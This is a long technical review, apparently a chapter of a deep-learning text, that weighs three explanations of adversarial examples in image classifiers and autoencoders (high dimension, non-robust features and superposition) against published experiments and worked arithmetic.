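Natural images vary in about 20 directions out of 3,072, so they look much more like concentrated data than like data spread evenly over a sphere. People also classify them robustly while making occasional mistakes, which the sphere theorem would rule out for evenly spread data. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists for concentrated data, and training may still fail to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, restates the sphere bound and judges that the bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

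### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues attribute a network's fragility to the set of images it assigns to a class, rather than to the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. Early signs suggested that this set is large. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of pure noise, and it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 percent of them.

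For a class c and images with D values between 0 and 1, Salvatore and colleagues define the region as

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c|x) > 0.9}

To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the probability of the class. After each step they clip the values back to the permitted range, and they stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They then measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

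(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²)

where the λ's are the variances along the samples' principal directions. Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 20.

For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's regions, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's regions had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

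Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and the starting noise already spreads evenly in every direction. A million samples of unmodified noise, as many as Salvatore and colleagues used, would have a ratio of about 3,063. If the search moves each noise image only slightly, the samples keep the measured dimension of the noise. The result would still show that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat, but the measured dimension would add little.

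Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They took random flat slices of image space, each passing through a training image from outside the target class, and searched each slice for a point that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of at least one half. A flat slice of dimension d generally meets a flat region of dimension k only if d + k is at least 3,072, so the dimension of the smallest slice in which the search succeeds gives an estimate of k for the target class. The estimate was above 3,000 for all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

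### Whether dimension drives robustness

If large regions cause fragility, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies from 0 to more than 70 percent. The regions' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust networks. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from a random noise image to the region rose from near zero to about 600, and distances from real photographs correlated closely with those from noise. Most images sampled from the regions looked like noise, but some from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

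The two trends may largely be the same trend, because a short search gives a small distance and leaves the samples with the high dimension of the noise. Distance and dimension would then be related whatever the shape of the region. The 18 networks also differed in their training, and Salvatore and colleagues did not vary dimension alone. Robustness also does not follow closely from dimension, since one network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 percent had regions with participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016.

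Fort and colleagues had found the opposite trend. In their experiments, networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. Wider networks and those trained on more data also had higher-dimensional regions. Both groups' results may hold, because random corruptions are a different test from deliberate attacks and the two groups measured dimension differently. If so, a high-dimensional class region is not a defect in every respect.

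Salvatore and colleagues also give a toy model to explain why dimension should matter. The class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random position in the D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R_eff)²

Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance outside the ellipsoid in the remaining d directions. With D = 3,072, the expected squared distance is about 509 for a large enough 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues report a value of about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and semi-axes drawn uniformly between 6 and 30.

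The formula does not reproduce that last value. The paper's appendix defines R_eff as the root mean square of the semi-axes, which is 19.3 here, so the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11. Finding the nearest point on the ellipsoid directly gives about 52, which agrees with the reported value. The formula is off because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere with an average radius, which ignores how far a random point lies outside the ellipsoid along its short axes. The distance still falls with dimension, because that fall comes mainly from the first term.

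Even so, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack that changes each of 3,072 values by at most 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. The toy model therefore shows why larger regions tend to be closer, but not why real ones are close enough to attack. And in Pal and colleagues' example, the regions on both sides of the flat cut have full dimension, yet the classifier is robust.

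### From codes to reconstructions

None of these experiments tested a model that reconstructs its input. Salvatore and colleagues came closest with CLIP, which has no fixed classes and is trained to give photographs and their captions similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent them). They adjusted noise images until the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and a caption's embedding reached 0.6, whereas real photographs score about 0.3 with simple captions.

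At CIFAR-10's image size, the resulting samples had a participation ratio of about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and about the same for a truck. At CLIP's normal image size, the ratio exceeded 135,000, and a caption of random letters gave the same result as a meaningful one. An attacker can therefore steer an encoder's output towards a target that corresponds to no image by making small adjustments to many pixels, or at least adjustments that leave an image looking like noise.

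CLIP has no decoder, however, and in an autoencoder a large shift in the code need not change the reconstruction much. A linear autoencoder trained to minimise squared error learns to project each image onto the flat subspace in which the data vary most. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the output can't change by more than the input did. In the numerical example, the perturbation has a length of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52 and the weight vector a length of 3.88, so the code shifts by 1.52 × 3.88 ≈ 5.9. The matching decoder undoes the scaling by 3.88, so the output moves by at most 1.52, even though the high dimension allowed a large shift in the code.

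High-dimensional regions are not evidence that such an autoencoder is fragile, either. Compressing 3,072 values to 20 numbers leaves 3,052 directions in which the input can change without affecting the code, so each code corresponds to a 3,052-dimensional set of inputs. An attacker who wants to give an image of a 3 the code of a 7 still has to change the image by as much as the two digits differ within the subspace. The toy model doesn't capture this because it places its ellipsoids at random, whereas training aligns the subspace with the directions in which real images differ.

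The sphere theorem does not need labels. We can count an input as a failure if its reconstruction differs from it by more than a fixed limit. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a small share of them are failures, almost every input is close to a failure. But reconstruction error changes gradually, so the nearby failure may be only just over the limit. To show that a slight change can turn a 3 into a 7, we would have to set the limit high enough to count only gross failures, and then show that the autoencoder sometimes fails that badly on natural inputs. Even then, the theorem would apply only if the data were spread out like points on the sphere.

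High dimension is therefore a firmer basis for predicting changes in latent codes than in decoded pictures. If an encoder's weights stay the same size as images gain pixels, smaller changes per pixel should be enough to move its code a given distance. Whether the decoded picture also changes depends on the decoder, which must turn that movement into a larger change than the attacker made.

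## The view that classifiers rely on real patterns people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the directions an attacker exploits carry real information about the label. In their view, the faint patterns that an attacker reverses predict the class in both the training set and new photographs, so training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them just as it rewards using a dog's ears. The earlier explanations treat these directions as meaningless, either because training left them unconstrained or because tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up.

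This view would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different design, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same patterns. People may also be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They scored well above chance on most of the images.

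### What makes a feature useful or robust

For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Leaving aside their adjustable thresholds, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

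E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, which means the attacker can turn evidence for the right label into evidence for the wrong one.

In another two-dimensional example, the class means are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Each mean is therefore one standard deviation from zero on both axes. Either coordinate alone classifies 84 percent of points correctly, and after scaling both have the same usefulness, 0.71. Goh (2019) derives a formula for linear features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. By this formula, an attack of length ε reduces usefulness to 0.71 − 0.71ε for the first coordinate and 0.71 − 71ε for the second. The first coordinate therefore remains useful under any attack shorter than 1, while the second remains useful only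 under attacks shorter than 0.01.

The best linear classifier uses both. It weights each difference between the means by one over the variance, which gives the score

F(x) = 2·x1 + 200·x2

At a class mean, the score has magnitude 4 and the weight vector has length 200, so the boundary is only 0.02 away. This classifier is right 92 percent of the time. Ignoring the second coordinate would put the boundary 1 away from the mean but reduce accuracy to 84 percent.

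In the earlier example of an untrained boundary, the weight on the second axis was arbitrary, and removing it did not reduce accuracy. Here the data determine the weight, and more data would only make the estimate more precise. Tanay and Griffin allowed for this case, noting that a low-variance direction may help to separate the classes.

Modelling the data does not remove the fragility either. A perfect generative model of these classes has the same difference in log-probability, 2·x1 + 200·x2, and so the same boundary. Rejecting improbable inputs hardly helps, because the nearest boundary point is only two standard deviations from the class mean, and about one in seven of the class's own points lie farther out. At that boundary point, the two classes are equally probable. The theoretical model in Ilyas and colleagues' paper is also generative and fits a normal distribution to each class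 by maximum likelihood. They prove that its vulnerability comes from a mismatch between distance measured in the data's standard deviations and the ordinary distance that limits the attacker.

Models trained to minimise squared reconstruction error can ignore patterns that classifiers use. With a one-number code, a linear autoencoder keeps almost exactly the first axis. Discarding the rest loses less than 0.01 percent of the total variance, so encoding a pattern there would barely reduce the error, even if the pattern predicts the class as well as the first coordinate does. A change of 0.02 along the second axis barely affects the autoencoder's output.

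Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to both coordinates has a similar effect. It swamps the second pattern, and the best boundary for the noisy data is 0.71 from each mean. Learning the pattern would therefore help a diffusion model at its lowest noise levels but very little at higher ones. The prediction for generative models depends on how precisely they capture low-variance patterns, which also matters for whether generative classifiers avoid such shortcuts.

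### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features. They trained an ordinary classifier and chose a target class for each training image. They then perturbed the image to make the classifier assign it to the target class, and labelled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, so to a person the images looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

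Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. In one, they picked each target at random, so the visible content of an image did not help predict its label. In the other, they gave every image of one class the label of the next, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify every clean image. They also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes of animals.

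| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 percent | 96.6 percent |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 percent | 87.9 percent |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7 percent | 64.4 percent |

Guessing would score 10 or 11 percent.

An untrained boundary alone would not produce these results. When x2 is 0 throughout the data, an attacker can exploit a tilted boundary by changing x2, and a new classifier can learn to predict the false labels from x2. But what it learns does not help on clean data, where x2 is 0. In the small-variance example, by contrast, a classifier that has learned to use only x2 gets 84 percent of clean points right.

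The shifted targets also make it possible to compare visible and faint patterns, because both predict the training labels. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and the shifted label to 16.2 percent, so it relied more on the faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier instead, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 percent. A possible reason why the first network relied more on faint patterns comes from Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), which proves, for a simplified kind of data, that standard training mainly learns non-robust features when these are dense and the robust ones are sparse.

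The experiment is a stricter test than the definition. If x1 is a robust feature that predicts the label and x2 is always 0 in the data, then x1 + 10·x2 also predicts the label, but a small change to x2 can reverse it. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although x2 contains no information. Goh points out that a robust useful feature mixed with a useless fragile one can meet the definition in this way. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network trained on shifted targets could not have learned to classify clean images from such mixtures.

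### What else the new network could have learned

Goh raises a separate concern in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), which is that perturbing an image towards "cat" may slightly strengthen visible cat features as well as faint ones. With random targets, visible features start out uncorrelated with the label, so strengthening them even slightly gives a new network something to learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features only and tested it on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy with random targets and 6.81 percent with shifted targets, which is worse than guessing.

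Goh compares the 23.5 percent with a total of 88 percent, which matches the ImageNet experiment. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 percent, so the leak is a larger part of the result than Goh suggests, and nonlinear robust features might account for more. The accuracy with shifted targets is lower, but it is much better evidence.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target version on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On PathMNIST, one of these sets, the new network reached 59.24 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing, but some of that accuracy may also come from leakage. Leakage doesn't affect their comparison with adversarial training. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images from 88.55 to 76.08 percent, the kind of drop the small-variance example predicts. It raised accuracy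 on images altered by blur, noise and other common corruptions from 24.89 to 45.78 percent.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the new network is simply recovering the old one's knowledge from its mistakes. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The original authors reply that a mistake can pass on a useful feature. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network trained on that label may learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

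The argument is weaker against the shifted targets. With these targets, the label depends only on the true class, so anything learned from the old network must come from the perturbation. If the perturbation contained only the old network's quirks, learning them wouldn't help with clean images.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some perturbations fool one network but rarely transfer to others. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, still gave the correct label. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the attack succeeded on the original network 98.6 percent of the time. The same images led a freshly trained network to the target class only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for an ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-target experiment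 with his perturbations, the new network classified 2.5 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for ordinary attacks.

Nakkiran's results with ordinary attacks also weaken the claim that networks prefer faint patterns, because the preference seems to depend on the attack. With the same limit of 8/255, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4 percent of the time and the correct label 23.7 percent. With attacks limited by Euclidean length instead, it gave the correct label slightly more often, 33.2 percent of the time compared with 27.3 percent for the shifted label.

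Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. It consists of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes robustly against changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its classification of almost every test image. The boundary view describes this kind of overfitting.

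In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a network would still have reason to use fragile patterns that predict the label. This claim is weaker than the title of their original paper suggests, and Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict it.

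In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They ran each image and its adversarial version through four other networks of the same design, and counted the example as a bug if those networks' outputs hardly changed. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up a sizable share of the successful attacks when the permitted change was small, but most larger attacks exploited patterns that the networks shared.

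Bugs, the examples designed not to transfer, were also less stable. After the shifts, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in training, they went back to their original label 86 percent of the time, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label 95 percent of the time. Shared behaviour between networks is only indirect evidence of a pattern in the data, since networks of the same design could also share a flaw. The superposition view, in which networks pack overlapping features together, offers another explanation of why networks can learn from mislabelled images.

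### Removing the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the data cause the problem, removing them should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tried this with the last layer of features, g(x), in an adversarially trained classifier. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted it to minimise

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

where x_r is the adjusted image. They gave x_r the label of x. Features that the robust classifier does not use should then come from the unrelated starting image and tell a new network nothing about the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary classifier's features.

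| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.25 | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25 percent | 4.49 percent | 0 percent |
| Ordinary training, images matched to an ordinary classifier | 87.68 percent | 0.82 percent | 0 percent |
| Ordinary training, images matched to a robust classifier | 85.40 percent | 48.20 percent | 21.85 percent |
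| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83 percent | 82.48 percent | 70.90 percent |

Changing only the training data greatly improved accuracy under attack, but much less than adversarial training did. Part of the gap comes from the artificial look of the adjusted images. Under attacks of length 0.25, a network trained on them correctly classified 62.49 percent of test images adjusted in the same way, compared with about 48 percent of ordinary test images.

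The gain shrinks under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, ordinary training on the adjusted images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. They found that the adjusted images still contained non-robust features. The procedure can't guarantee their removal, because it controls only the features that one robust classifier uses and assumes that adjusting those doesn't affect the others.

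### Training without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They compared supervised classification with three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and a diffusion model. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to produce similar codes for two altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image.

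Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, by matching the features of supervised classifiers as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained each kind of model on each version. Then they trained a linear classifier on the model's internal features, using the same constructed images with their labels, and tested it on ordinary images. They define relative usefulness as

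accuracy after training on the constructed images / accuracy after training on the original images

and take the lowest value among the four kinds of training as the cross-paradigm score. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues report 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet retained 0.645 of the original accuracy under supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model.

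Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They argue that a feature that captures something real about an image should help a model regardless of its training task. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a classifier learns to associate it with a label.

However, the two datasets differ in more than the robustness of their features. Li and colleagues limited the change from the unrelated starting image to a length of 0.5 for the non-robust images, but set no limit for the robust ones. A robust image labelled "dog" could therefore come to look like a dog, while a non-robust one still looked like its starting image. A model that sees no labels will mostly learn the visible content, which in the non-robust images has nothing to do with the label. The linear classifier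 was trained on the same images, so it would score badly even if the model had learned excellent features for ordinary photographs. Training the classifier on ordinary photographs would have shown whether the model had learned such features.

The low scores therefore don't refute the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the faint patterns predict labels in natural images. They suggest that training a model for other tasks does little to make it encode the patterns a classifier uses. Similarly, in the small-variance example, the autoencoder discards a coordinate that predicts the class as well as the one it keeps.

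The second finding concerns robustness. Li and colleagues trained encoders on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. Robust accuracy was 0.23 percent for contrastive learning and 2.73 percent for masked image modelling. They conclude that robust data alone do not make a model robust and that the training method also matters. But a supervised network trained on the same images reached only 3.52 percent, so there was little robustness to carry over to other kinds of training. On a different robust dataset, closer to the original one, a supervised network had a robust accuracy of 18.93 percent under attacks of length 0.5, not far below the 21.85 percent that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Ilyas and colleagues also say that they never meant to attribute adversarial examples purely to the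 dataset.

Li and colleagues also report that adversarial examples transfer well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways. The poor transfer depends partly on how they built the attack. Their standard attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51 to 70.31 percent, while a simpler version, which pushed an image's code away from its original value, reduced it to 33.20 percent. They accept that the separation between kinds of training is not absolute.

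Self-supervised models may have fragile patterns of their own. Li and colleagues built more non-robust datasets from noise images, using self-supervised models to make the perturbations. Contrastive learning on the images made with a contrastive model reached 60.02 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while supervised training on the same images reached 18.71 percent. For images made with a diffusion model, a new diffusion model reached 31.08 percent and no other kind of training exceeded 18.07 percent. The difference was much smaller for images made with a masked-image model, where masked image modelling reached 22.19 percent and contrastive learning 21.65 percent.

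A model trained without labels can therefore respond to faint patterns that matter little to a classifier. Avoiding the classifier's non-robust features would not be enough to protect an autoencoder or a diffusion model from attack. However, these experiments measured classification accuracy, and a pattern that changes a model's internal features may barely change the picture it produces.

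## The view that packing features together causes the fragility

How a model stores its internal features partly determines whether a change to them reaches its output. In this view, a feature is any property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations, whether or not it predicts a label. A layer with 20 dimensions can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to store features this way, and that superposition makes them easier to attack.

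Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.2. When the first feature is fully on, a readout along the second direction gives 0.2, even if the second feature is absent. This does little harm on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. Few features then interfere at once, and a ReLU with a slightly negative bias removes small false readings. But an attacker can change all the features slightly at once, choosing the sign of each change so that the interference adds up.

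The arithmetic resembles the sum over pixels in the high-dimension view, but the proposed cause is different. On this view, features overlap because the layer is too small to keep them separate, so a wider layer or fewer features should make the network more robust, even if the number of input dimensions stays the same.

### A toy autoencoder under attack

The standard toy model of superposition is itself an autoencoder:

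x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x lists the strengths of 100 features. The matrix W compresses them into 20 numbers, and its transpose expands those back to 100. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction x' and x, and an attack tries to increase it.

The model has no classes, so it has no decision boundary and no labels for its features to predict. Its inputs also vary in all 100 directions, so none of its weights go untrained, unlike some in the networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed. Elhage and colleagues add that even unlimited data might not remove the weakness, because packing sparse features together is the best solution for this model.

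Row i of WᵀW shows how strongly each input feature affects reconstructed feature i. Without overlap, the row would be a 1 and 99 zeros. Suppose instead that all 100 directions have length 1 and spread as evenly as 20 dimensions allow. The squares in each row then add up to 100/20 = 5. The feature's own entry accounts for 1, which leaves 4 for the other 99, so the typical overlap is

√(4/99) ≈ 0.20

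and the length of the row is √5 ≈ 2.24. The most damaging perturbation of feature i is proportional to its row. If the perturbation has length 0.1, it moves the reconstructed feature, before the ReLU, by

0.1 × 2.24 ≈ 0.22

Only 0.045 of this comes from changing the feature itself. The attacker changes each of the other features by about 0.009, and those changes together contribute 0.18.

| Perturbation of length 0.1 | Shift with 100 features in 20 dimensions | Shift with no overlap |
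|---|---|---|
| Worst case for one feature | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Random direction (typical) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The tenfold gap between the worst case and a random direction exists even when no features overlap, because the input has 100 dimensions. Superposition adds only the factor of 2.24.

The effect on the whole reconstruction can be larger. With evenly spread directions, WᵀW is five times a projection onto a 20-dimensional subspace, so a perturbation within that subspace comes out five times as long, again before the ReLU. The best linear autoencoder with the same subspace would use the projection without this gain, but it would return each feature at only a fifth of its true strength. The gain that lets the toy model return features at full strength also amplifies an attack.

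The bias partly offsets the shift for features that are absent. With a bias of −0.2, the worst-case shift of 0.22 would make an absent feature appear at a strength of only 0.02 on an otherwise empty input, while a feature that is already on can move by the full 0.22.

A nonlinear decoder makes dense packing worthwhile. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features sharing one dimension. When the features are sparse enough, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

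The prediction that a tighter code makes an autoencoder more fragile also depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. An image autoencoder with a short code might therefore lose detail instead of packing its features more tightly. Its attacker also has to change pixels and can't set the features directly, so the toy model's figures don't apply to attacks on trained image autoencoders.

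### Controlling the amount of overlap

Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity to control how much superposition the model learned. They allowed perturbations up to 10 percent of the average input length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because most of the ReLUs were off, a case of gradient masking. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

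Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with the same 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying the probability that a feature is present from 1.0 to 0.1. To avoid masking, they added a little noise to each input before taking one step along the gradient. They scored each model by how many times more vulnerable it was than the model trained with every feature always present, which had no superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 with the calculated attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used.

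Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. To check the result with the data held fixed, they trained a second set of models on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. At each sparsity level, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

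Adversarial training is designed to reduce vulnerability, though, and could do so in several ways at once. It also reduces superposition, which fits the theory but does not prove that this reduction made the models robust. Elhage and colleagues had to use attacks as large as 80 percent of the input's length to eliminate superposition completely, so at realistic attack sizes a model can become more robust and still keep much of its superposition.

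Two of Gorton and Lewis's results show that vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. It dropped noticeably when the models stored their features in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others.

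The ReLU may explain the drop. When features form opposite pairs and one feature of a pair is on, the other's readout is strongly negative, so a small attack can't switch it on. When features are spread evenly, many absent features have readouts close to zero, so a small attack can make them appear. The length of the rows can't explain the drop, because 40 features in 20 dimensions give rows of length √2 in both arrangements.

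### Traces of superposition in an image classifier

Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis had to infer superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. If a network packs in more features, a sparse autoencoder limited to the same number of active directions should rebuild its activations less accurately.

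They applied this to versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. More robust networks had lower reconstruction error at a given number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. But a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions overall, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much its features overlap.

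They also counted how many dictionary directions were active. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. In the earlier stages, the many-step attack raised the count by between 12 and 39 percent. This fits the idea that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer, so that the disturbance grows with depth. But the count might have risen only because the dictionary fits attacked images poorly and needs more directions to describe them.

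These experiments changed robustness and measured a sign of superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to run the reverse test, which would vary superposition in a real network and measure robustness.

### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classifier whose feature overlaps they could control. Each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear encoder W_e compresses the input to m numbers, and a linear decoder turns these into logits for k classes. Because the labelling rule is explicit, they could recompute the correct label after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

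To raise the logit of class t relative to class s as much as possible, the perturbation should be proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where w_t and w_s are the decoder's weight vectors for the two classes. If the class directions overlap, this vector also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by following gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits in a linear network. It would hold with no overlap at all.

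Their experiments that vary the overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When they added classes without adding dimensions, robust accuracy fell. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but robust accuracy was 87.2 percent for ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1 percent for eight classes in two dimensions, so tight packing did far more damage than the number of classes.

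Stevinson and colleagues also suggest why adversarial examples transfer between models. If one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. They varied the correlations between input features and compared networks trained from different starting weights. With independent features, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When some features tended to occur in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When a pattern of correlation linked all the classes, the arrangements became almost identical and 98 percent transferred.

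On this view, the vulnerable direction can be a mixture of features that happen to overlap with the target class. It need not predict that class, unlike the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Gorton and Lewis suggest that because such mixtures are made of useful features, they also explain why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images, but the pair did not test this.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the logits of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. One gave the effect of the perturbation on every class's logit, estimated from the gradients. The other gave the effect that the overlaps between class directions would predict. They left out the original and target classes, which would have inflated the agreement.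 The results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were:

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 percent | 11.5 percent |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 percent | 12.9 percent |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 percent | 13.4 percent |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 percent | 13.8 percent |

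The correlations show that overlaps affect the side effects of an attack. The last column supports the theory much less, because robust accuracy hardly changed even though overlap fell by four fifths. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly afterwards fell from 20 percent at the narrowest width to 15 percent at the widest.

Robust accuracy stayed flat while accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images rose, which Stevinson and colleagues take as a sign that the vulnerability does not simply reflect a lack of capacity. The flat robust accuracy is also evidence that overlap between classes in the last layer did not make these transformers fragile. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, because the experiment did not control that overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial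 examples, not that it is necessary.

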